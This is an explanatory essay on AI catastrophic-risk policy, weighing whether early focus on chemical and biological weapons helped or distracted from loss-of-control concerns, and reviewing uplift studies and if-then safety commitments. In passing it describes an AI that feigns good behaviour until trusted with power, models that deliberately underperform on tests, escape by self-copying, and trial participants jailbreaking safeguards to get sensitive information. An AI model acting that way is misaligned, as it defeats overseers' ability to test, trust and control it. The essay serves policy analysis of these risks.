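# Weapons of mass destruction as the first focus of AI catastrophic risk policy: stepping stone or distraction?

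## What is the dispute, and how did chemical and biological weapons come first?

In 2022 and 2023, governments and technology companies began to write rules against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI). They first worked on the danger that an AI model would help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Policy documents usually group these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. Many AI researchers had a different worry, that a capable AI system might do great damage without anyone asking it to.

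People who work on AI policy still disagree about whether it was wise to start with weapons. Some say it was a stepping stone, in that lawmakers, companies and testing bodies built tools for the weapons problem and later applied them to AI systems that act outside human control. Others say it was a distraction that drew attention, effort or credibility away from other risks, partly because advocates claimed more about bioweapons than the evidence supported. Both views can be right, since a legal definition may prove useful even where the public argument for it did damage.

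### Two kinds of danger

Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses an AI system to do deliberate harm. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of its developer or user and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The term "autonomy risks" covers both loss of control and AI research that AI systems carry out themselves.

Both worries centre on frontier models. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a scope paper for an international meeting that autumn, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That standard shifts as models improve, and legislators often replace it with a set amount of computing power used in training.

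Arguments about weapons depend on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an older biosecurity concern about who can get hold of dangerous knowledge. Its key question is whether a model adds anything to what the internet already offers. A chatbot gives no uplift if it only repeats information found in any library, even if its answer looks alarming.

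The division between misuse and loss of control is now widely used. The South Korean internet company NAVER uses it in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, classifies biological and chemical risks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". It defines loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An AI agent that evades its operators for a day before they shut it down might fit a looser definition but would not fit this one, so the choice of definition affects how many incidents are counted.

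In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorts dangers by who causes them and whether they are intentional, and lists suitable safeguards for each. The two dangers compare as follows under this scheme.

| | Help with CBRN weapons | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person, with the model as a tool | The AI system |
| Who means harm | The person | Possibly nobody; the system need only be competent enough to carry out a harmful plan |
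| Safeguards particular to it | Identity checks on customers, detection of malicious users, stronger security around the model | Monitoring of AI agents, rules for their use, AI designs that do not act on their own |
| Safeguard common to both | Tests of what the model can do | Tests of what the model can do |

Much of the stepping-stone claim depends on the bottom row. In Chin's scheme, both dangers come from a model succeeding at something people do not want, so in both cases a developer has to find out beforehand what the model can do. The row above it supports the sceptics. An identity check may keep a would-be attacker from using a model, but it does not stop a model from misbehaving inside its developer's own network. Chin also describes a gradual loss of control, in which many AI systems displace human labour until people lose their autonomy. Weapons work helps least with this problem,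 because no test of a single model would reveal it.

In practice, misuse and loss of control overlap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. One category covered people who deliberately use AI for weapons or cyberattacks. Another covered dangerous capabilities in AI systems, whether the harm came through misuse, a system pursuing the wrong goals or an accident. The researchers concede that an AI helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The experts placed both among the five most severe risks, and gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. The researchers warn against reading this average of opinions as a real-world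 frequency. The overlap also appears in Chin's work, where the illustrative AI takeover relies on a bioweapon that the AI itself creates. A test of weapons knowledge therefore has some bearing on loss of control even without a malicious user.

### From a drug-discovery program to Bletchley Park

The first of the experiments that drew attention to weapons used drug-discovery software rather than a chatbot. A Swiss arms control conference had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, to explain how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's scientists took software that penalised toxicity when it proposed new molecules and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours the program had proposed about 40,000 molecules,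 including known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar compounds that it predicted to be highly toxic. The company made none of them. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022), a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described the exercise.

The team then briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London who co-wrote the commentary, hoped it would lead to policy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory, and that regulation could be premature. Much of the later dispute over evidence repeats this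 disagreement.

A year later, the concern moved to general-purpose chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that such models would put pandemic-class agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training, but the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet.

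The two exercises concerned different technologies. The drug-discovery program generated candidate molecules, some of them new. A chatbot mostly spreads what specialists already know, and *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) identifies its main risk as making existing capabilities accessible to more people. Advocates nevertheless cite the two together. Chaudhry and Klein use both to argue for compulsory testing in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. They also ask for limits on the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run and alter it.

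Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, testified to the US Senate on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei 2023) sorted AI risks by when they would arise. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, people might misuse models that had become good at science and engineering, especially in biology. In the longer term, systems might become autonomous enough to threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei asked the senators to focus on the medium-term risks. Anthropic had spent six months studying the biological risk with biosecurity experts and had found that existing models could fill in some of the harder steps towards an attack, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that later models would fill in the rest unless developers added safeguards.

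The same document contains an early version of the stepping-stone claim. Amodei wrote that because long-term risks are abstract and distant, it might be best to approach them through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". He said testing should give top priority to misuse that threatened national security, but could also measure whether autonomous systems could escape control. He noted that a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, was already trying to develop tests for this.

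The senators also worried about runaway AI. In *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, chair Richard Blumenthal opens with the public's fear of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", then imagines one that resists being turned off. The news coverage was narrower, with Reuters headlining its story *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

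According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more reports followed and helped bring the concern to the top of government. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and around the same time President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included a plan to study the danger. Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's scope paper focused on two risks, misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums.

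The summit held separate sessions on misuse and loss of control. The UK government's summary of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), records a view from the misuse session that the latest models already made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers. Participants in the session on loss of control judged existing systems relatively easy to control, but could not rule out an existential threat from future ones and raised the possibility of pausing some development. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union then endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

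Loss of control was thus on the official agenda from 2023. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the summit with moving long-term risks to the forefront of the safety debate. Weapons came first in the more limited sense that officials thought current models already made this danger a little worse, so they could begin testing for it at once. Peppin and colleagues record that by 2024 the new government institutes in Britain and the United States were developing tests for biological risk, and several leading companies were evaluating their own models for it.

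### Who disagrees

- Safety advocates who defend the early focus, Amodei among them, see it as practice for governing more autonomous systems.
- Other safety advocates think loss of control the graver danger and fear that weapons took its place in the public mind or made later warnings harder to believe.
- Critics who put present harms first want regulators to deal with the systems people already use; Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term", as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports.
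- Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone may download, object that rules on models would hurt science without stopping attackers, a case that Dean Ball made in early 2024 in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.
- Biosecurity specialists tend to ask what else limits an attacker, where AI researchers ask how a model could help build the weapon, a difference that Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* describes.
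- Officials have to decide which risks to test for, with what money and under whose authority.

### What would count as evidence

The order of events proves little about whether the early focus on weapons was a stepping stone or a distraction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that by November 2026, international initiatives on "red lines" for AI named unauthorised self-replication and power-seeking alongside help with weapons. A defender of the early focus can argue that these additions grew out of the work on weapons. A sceptic can answer that autonomy would have reached those lists anyway, once AI systems began to act for themselves. Making progress on the dispute requires breaking the two claims into parts and asking, for each, what would probably have happened without the early work on weapons.

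Part of the stepping-stone claim is that legal definitions written with weapons in mind brought autonomy risks under the same duties. The best support would be a statute that lists evasion of human control beside CBRN weapons and attaches the same obligations to both, together with a drafting history showing that the weapons clause came first and helped the rest to pass. A law that covers only weapons would count against the claim, as would a loss-of-control clause that no regulator uses. The focus on weapons was unnecessary if legislators passed bills based on loss of control alone, and it probably helped if such bills failed where bills covering both risks passed. The Bletchley Declaration cannot settle the question because governments accepted the two dangers together.

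Several developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), and to delay if those safeguards are not ready. The stepping-stone claim would gain support if a company applied the procedure it developed for weapons to autonomy, then held back a model or added protections because of the result. Vague autonomy thresholds with no safeguards attached would weaken the claim, as would a company dropping its autonomy threshold as its models approached it. If a company's first policy already contained both kinds of threshold, they may share an origin, so their presence alone would not show that the weapons threshold led to the autonomy one.

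The last part of the claim concerns testing bodies, chiefly the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to an American institute founded the same year. Weapons testing would clearly be a stepping stone if these bodies got their budgets, secure facilities and access to unreleased models because of it, and staff later used those resources to study autonomous behaviour. If the bodies had separate autonomy teams from the start, that work would owe less to weapons testing, and a mandate that shrank to weapons and cyberattacks would count against the claim. The methods, at least, did not depend on weapons testing, since the Alignment Research Center was working on tests for escape by July 2023. It is unclear whether ministers would have paid for a public institute to run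 such tests without the focus on weapons.

The distraction claim includes two charges, one about credibility and one about attention. The first is that advocates overstated the bioweapon danger and that people discounted their later warnings as a result. This charge would have strong support if lawmakers cited weak bioweapon evidence as their reason for rejecting rules on autonomy. Objections based only on cost or competition with China would not support it, because those opponents would probably have objected anyway. Part of the charge can be checked directly, because the two to three years in Amodei's forecast ran out between July 2025 and July 2026. If models did come to give substantial uplift, the early warnings should have earned credibility. Advocates might also have met more disbelief if they had opened with long-term risks, which Amodei conceded in 2023 "might sound like science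 fiction".

The charge that weapons work takes attention from other risks has to specify which risk is neglected, because critics have different ones in mind. Some mean loss of control, while others mean discrimination or jobs. In each case the evidence would be in budgets, staff time and legislative hearings. If work on the neglected risk fell as weapons work rose, that would support the charge, and if both grew, that would count against it. Even a fall would need interpreting. The British government deliberately sent bias and automation to other forums, which looks like a sensible division of labour if those forums then acted and like displacement if they did not. The source of the money also matters, because funds from a general AI safety budget could have gone to other risks, whereas funds from a defence or biosecurity budget probably would not have.

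## What was the strategic case for starting with weapons?

In July 2023, Dario Amodei gave the Senate a reason to attend to biology before runaway AI. Of the dangers he described, medium-term misuse had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Advocates argued some of their other reasons in print and left others unspoken. Holden Karnofsky made the fullest written case in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

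### Why weapons looked like the easier place to begin

Hardly anyone in politics defends chemical or biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, and conventions of 1972 and 1993 banned states from making or keeping them. A government that wants to stop AI models from helping with such weapons therefore needs no new agreement about what counts as harm. Advocates seldom made this argument explicitly, but it helps explain why Amodei's warning alarmed senators of both parties.

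Governments could also draw on existing experts and institutions. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, points out that policymakers already have a range of tools against biological harm besides controls on AI. Biosecurity experts could tell legislators what to ask for. In written testimony to a Senate health subcommittee in November 2023, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked Congress to make developers test models that posed significant risks of misuse, and to have an agency audit those models and report on any further powers it needed. But existing controls can also weaken the case for a rule about AI. Karnofsky conceded in his first Carnegie Endowment paper that strict enough limits on access to materials and DNA synthesis might stop even an attacker who had excellent advice.

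With weapons, a person intends the harm. A minister can accept that terrorists exist and would welcome an expert adviser without deciding whether software can have aims. The case for worrying about loss of control depends on more premises, and evidence for them may be hard to get. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggested that an AI system that wanted power might do best to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. People worried about such a system would have little bad behaviour to show a sceptic.

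Weapons risks are also well suited to experiments. Researchers can give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, set both a harmless task about as difficult as the dangerous one, and compare the results. Autonomy was harder to define and measure. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an essay by a researcher who tests AI agents, suggests that people start worrying when an agent can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. The essay concedes that this threshold "lacks legibility and reproducibility" and suggests using concrete tasks as a proxy.

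The advantage in testing proved smaller than advocates had hoped. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial.

### The if-then commitment, step by step

Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he worked on if-then commitments with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. It had grown out of the Alignment Research Center, whose work on tests for escape Amodei had mentioned to the Senate. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. These ties matter because his proposals concern what those companies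 would have to do.

Karnofsky explains the idea in his September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment through one extended example about weapons. The example starts with a tripwire, his word for a capability threshold. A model crosses this one if it could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. For illustration, he supposes that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%. A model that can supply dangerous facts but not this level of coaching has not crossed the tripwire.

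The developer then has to find out how close a model is. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which is obviously out of the question. Karnofsky lists cheaper substitutes:

- Participants could attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism.
- Human experts could play the part of a future model and advise novices by text message, which would reveal where advice helps most and whether the supposed danger is real.
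- Developers could simply quiz the model on chemistry and biology, the most common method when he wrote.

Failing a quiz suggests that a model is far from the tripwire, but a model that passes might still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance and check that it has not memorised the answers. Because of these uncertainties, Karnofsky suggests that safeguards take effect somewhat before a model reaches the tripwire.

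The safeguards have to protect against both jailbreaking and theft. A customer might jailbreak the model by talking it out of its refusals. To guard against this, the developer can train the model to refuse, monitor requests or try to remove the dangerous knowledge, and then have a dedicated team attack the defences. A thief might copy the model's weights and undo the refusal training, so the developer has to store the weights securely enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Publishing the weights would make that impossible, so the same rule would seem to forbid open release. Karnofsky leaves that question open because he thinks open models may bring large benefits.

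A developer that cannot provide the safeguards must not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing further development once warning signs appeared. He also allowed for an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme was close to building more capable models.

People later disagreed about how firm a promise this was. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay published after he led a revision of Anthropic's policy, denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal. When the essay was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that "if needed, we will delay" would be an odd way to promise a delay only if competitors delayed too. The escape clause supports Karnofsky's account of what he meant, but a reader who saw only the short definition could easily have expected a firmer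 promise.

### Why people who disagree might accept the same rule

Karnofsky's main political argument is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same rule, one that requires costly safeguards only after a model reaches the tripwire. Someone who expects such models next year wants safeguards soon and expects the rule to deliver them. Someone who expects them in thirty years, or never, sees no reason to burden the industry, but under this rule would expect to pay for little beyond testing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the founding statement of the idea, made the same appeal to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry.

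This bargain only postpones the dispute. As models approach the tripwire, the two camps have to agree on whether one has crossed it, and they are likely to interpret an ambiguous test differently. Anthropic, for example, had hoped that reaching a threshold such as the ability to support bioweapons production from start to finish would be a good moment to press governments and other companies to act. In February 2026 it wrote that this plan had largely failed, because its own uncertainty about the test results left it with a weak case to present to outsiders.

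The other main argument is that voluntary rules give regulators something to build on. Companies can try tests and safeguards, learn what is practical and change their policies faster than a legislature can amend a statute. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which more organisations would publish commitments over the next year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulators could then adopt the practices that worked. He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and wanted governments to set stricter rules than developers would set for themselves.

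By 2026 he saw partial success. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he observed that much of the most promising regulation amounted to a requirement to have such a policy. But lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky also expected the commitments to help companies plan, because a developer that knows which safeguards it will need can hire for them in advance. He told 80,000 Hours that as soon as Anthropic adopted its policy, the company's security team asked for the extra staff it said it needed to comply, and got them.

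None of these arguments depends on weapons, since a conditional rule about cyberattacks or escape could also attract people with different timelines and teach regulators what works. The paper introduces weapons as a commonly discussed risk and does not claim that they are the gravest one. The case for starting with them therefore rests on practical advantages, mainly that officials already understood the harm and researchers could design tests for it.

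### How autonomy entered the list of tripwires

The September paper mentioned autonomy only in passing and promised a fuller list. Three months later, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Each had to involve a plausible danger that might arrive fairly soon and that only demanding safeguards could contain. He looked for a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Each tripwire also had to be specific enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that developers could in principle run and use for key decisions, even if easier tests were more practical day to day.

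| Tripwire in Karnofsky's list | Who might do the harm |
|---|---|
| Coaching a non-expert to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Terrorists or other individuals |
| Raising mid-level state weapons programmes to the standard of a well-funded team of top experts | States |
| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the standard of leading intelligence services | States |
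| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws | Hackers, including states with a stolen model |
| Greatly lowering the cost of changing people's views | Political actors; in an extreme case, an AI system |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | States or companies in a race; AI systems with goals of their own |

Karnofsky's paper discusses autonomy mainly in terms of AI research. He estimated that the top research teams each employed no more than a few hundred people, and that a model able to replace them could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then become so fast that developers lost track of what their methods were producing, including models with dangerous goals. He called the resulting risks "speculative and highly debatable", but noted that some people put the stakes as high as extinction. The paper mentions the ability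 to evade human oversight near the end, outside its main list, as a further possibility alongside general skill at planning and coordination.

A practical reason for this choice was that developers can compare a model's work with their own engineers' work, but would find it much harder to stage a realistic test of whether a model would evade its overseers when it mattered. Karnofsky also left out some capabilities when another tripwire could serve as an early warning, and he thought skill at AI research would be some indication of a model's general ability to carry out large projects.

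The safeguards were harder to extend beyond weapons. For the basic weapons tripwire, a developer knows it needs reliable refusals and secure weights, even if both are difficult to achieve. For automated AI research, Karnofsky asked for security against the strongest espionage agencies, regulatory oversight, international coordination and a plan to prevent or detect AI systems that seek power. He wanted a wide consensus of specialists behind that plan, but acknowledged that their science was young. The weapons example thus gave developers a way to decide when to worry about autonomy, but little guidance on what to do next.

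### What advocates said they intended, and what critics infer

The designers of if-then commitments had both weapons and AI autonomy in mind from the beginning. In September 2023 METR illustrated its proposal with two examples, one about bioweapons and one about AI systems that copy themselves and spread. It hoped that company policies would provide "practice" for wider rules on all kinds of dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky's choice of example in 2024 presented the idea more narrowly.

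Amodei came closest to predicting that policy on weapons would lead to policy on loss of control when he told the Senate that imminent risks could serve as practice for distant ones. Karnofsky made a more general prediction in the Carnegie Endowment paper. He wrote that many dangers call for similar safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, so these might also help with risks that nobody had yet thought of. Neither predicted that a law about weapons would lead legislators to regulate loss of control. That account is an interpretation of later events, and it would be wrong to describe it as the advocates' plan.

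Critics sometimes suspect that people who feared an AI takeover talked about terrorists because it sounded more respectable. Karnofsky's chosen example did differ from his deepest worry. He told 80,000 Hours that bioweapons ranked high among his concerns about AI, but that he cared most about AI systems or malicious people gaining more power than the rest of the world combined. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that weapons made by novices were not in the "maximal-stakes category" that he expected his readers to care about most.

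This gap does not amount to concealment. Karnofsky warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that sufficiently advanced AI would present enormous risks, and he published it while urging companies to adopt these policies. In the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, Amodei names the long-term danger before he turns to biology. Other advocates may have been less candid, but their private motives are much harder to document.

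### Objections in principle

The safeguards in the weapons example assume that the model will broadly behave as the developer intends. The developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests and then worries about outsiders who would undo the training. If the model itself is the adversary, filtering customers' requests does little good. Tests also become less trustworthy, because the model might do badly on purpose. Karnofsky urged researchers to study this possibility when he spoke to 80,000 Hours.

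The best reply is that one expensive safeguard, tight security around a model's weights, serves both purposes. METR argued that it would hinder thieves and might also stop a model from copying itself out. But the threat of a lone terrorist turned out to be a weak reason for such security. By 2025 Karnofsky had concluded that anyone able to steal a model, retrain it and run it would already have considerable resources and probably an easier way to do harm. The case for strict weight security therefore has to rest mostly on the risks of hostile states stealing models and of models escaping. METR also thought that developers might eventually need assurance that a self-replicating system had the aims they intended, which work on jailbreaks cannot provide.

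A more modest reply is that companies learn how to carry out difficult safety work. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's defences against weapons-related jailbreaks required many departments to cooperate on work that most of them would not otherwise have prioritised. Karnofsky took this as proof that a written policy can change what a company does. He expected the technical skills to carry over to future defences against misuse, but those skills do not help with the problem of an uncooperative model.

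Starting with weapons may also have set the pattern for later policies. Weapons risks suit a rule that draws one clear line and requires safeguards beyond it. Karnofsky admitted that such rules are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. A gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines could be a harm of that kind. He had expected to correct early mistakes by revising the policies often, but he told 80,000 Hours that outsiders treated revisions as betrayals, so first drafts lasted longer than he had intended.

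Developers did, however, extend the pattern. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose safety policies had come to address AI systems that improve AI on their own. METR's original pair of examples also suggests that the designers thought a conditional rule suited autonomy, so the rule's faults cannot all come from the choice to start with weapons. One fault comes from the conditional form itself and exists whether the threshold concerns pathogens or AI research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic came to believe that severe consequences for crossing a threshold gave it a reason not to declare that a model had done so.

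The remaining objection is about honesty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wants advocates to speak bluntly about extinction, thinks listeners can tell when somebody is holding back. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and might begin in as little as three years. Soares infers that the guests lacked courage, though some may simply have said what they believed. The story does show that advocates who use a weapons example can underestimate their audience.

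The best answer came from a friend of Soares who helped draft a Californian AI safety bill. The friend said that blunt warnings may have worked in 2025, but that does not show they would have worked in 2023. The objection is also weaker against advocates who disclose their larger fears. METR said it wanted a rule acceptable both to people who feared catastrophe and to people who did not. It also included its staff's worry about AI systems escaping human control in the original proposal, directly after the example about bioweapons, so officials could have known about that worry from the start.

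## How strong was the evidence for the bioweapon claims, and how strong is it now?

Advocates focused on weapons partly because researchers could measure the danger by experiment. But the experiments that policy papers cited in 2023 didn't measure how well people did without AI, which was the most important comparison. Researchers have since run better trials, and the results depend heavily on whether participants do written tasks or laboratory work.

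### The 2023 studies and their critic

In October 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues, a team linked to the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, asked whether publishing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic viruses. Participants with college to graduate training in biology used two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, to try to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. One version still refused dangerous requests. The researchers had retrained the other to comply and had also trained it on virology papers. Participants found several of the necessary steps but not all of them.

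Nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the study could not show whether the model had helped. The MIT classroom exercise from earlier that year also lacked this comparison. A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, focused on the omission in a long critique on an internet forum that autumn. 1a3orn followed up the citations about biological risk in a paper by GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. The paper advised developers to withhold a model's weights if the risks outweighed the benefits.

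Some of the citations led to background material on chemistry software. Others led to company statements, such as Anthropic's announcement that experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models for dangerous biological knowledge. Anthropic had published its conclusion but not the data. The remaining sources were a speculative essay and the MIT exercise, which other policy papers also cited. 1a3orn was still writing when the open-weights study appeared, and added it as another example of the same fault.

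1a3orn proposed two conditions for taking such a risk seriously: a model has to give uplift, and a lack of knowledge has to be what stops attackers. If nearly all the difficulty lies in materials and laboratory work, better instruction from a model removes very little of it. None of the cited work had tested either condition.

The critic also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, had funded many of the organisations involved, and suggested that it had either overlooked the flaw or paid for a conclusion decided in advance. Other forum members replied that the same funder had supported research that found AI to be a minor contributor to biological risk. The grants are not enough to establish what anyone intended, and the missing comparison is a serious fault regardless of who paid for the work.

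One of the open-weights study's authors joined the discussion and conceded the main point, that the study did not show that current open models raised the risk, because it had no search-engine group. The team had considered adding one and decided against it. The author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a model is valuable less for the facts it repeats than for its ability to answer a beginner's follow-up questions as an experienced colleague would. The author asked whether sceptics would also bet that language models would do almost nothing for drug research over the next three to ten years.

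That argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on the experiment. Another SecureBio employee offered a different defence, saying that specialists have some evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that if an organisation uses secret evidence to ask for laws, the evidence it does publish must be beyond reproach.

### What the 2024 trials could show

In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a study with a comparison that earlier evidence lacked. Small teams playing attackers spent several weeks planning a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. A few days later OpenAI reported a trial with 50 trained biologists and 50 students, in which half of each group could use GPT-4. GPT-4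 users scored higher on a ten-point accuracy scale, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the controlled studies that followed the early warnings found limited evidence of a substantial gain over the internet alone.

A small trial can find "no significant difference" even when there is a real effect, though people often read that result as "no effect". A significance test measures how easily chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one observed. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete some task unaided and that a model doubles the share to 10%. With 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it. Chance alone produces a gap of that size fairly often, so the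 researchers would have to report no significant difference even though the model had doubled the success rate.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A trial with too little power to detect a small effect can still rule out a very large one. If GPT-4 had turned laypeople into competent planners, the 2024 trials would probably have detected it, so they count against the bolder claims of 2023. They provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 gave a small advantage.

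At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on chatbots and on specialised AI tools for biological design, in the same paper that traced the idea of uplift to older biosecurity concerns. They found the research in both areas young, often speculative and weak in method, and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. They asked for experiments based on an explicit account of how an attack would happen. The review was a fair summary of the evidence in 2024, but within months a new generation of models had made its conclusions about chatbots much less secure.

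### Expert answers and a precaution in 2025

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Its questions describe practical virology laboratory problems that specialists solve from experience, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement from a list. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who later used the test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that experts who took it had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

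OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. It got about 44% of the questions right, while the experts averaged about 22%. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that the result at first shocked his team. He came to think that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of practice to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind. However, the test examined the model alone, and o3 still got more than half the questions wrong. A virologist might notice a bad answer that a beginner would miss.

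Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, roughly 63% against 25%. Graders scored the written plans, and nobody tried to carry one out. Zhang and colleagues note that trials of this kind had very few participants, sometimes eight or ten. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and it switched on the stronger safeguards that its policy attached to the next risk level. The precaution was sensible given the stakes, but a sceptic could fairly object that it was better evidence of Anthropic's caution than of what Opus 4 could do.

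### Two trials with opposite headlines

In February 2026 two teams published larger trials, both using models from around mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, spent two months on written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did a single long task, either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

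Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Much of this evidence comes from the ten people who answered the written questions. Participants also knew when they had AI help, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the public questions online. But those flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

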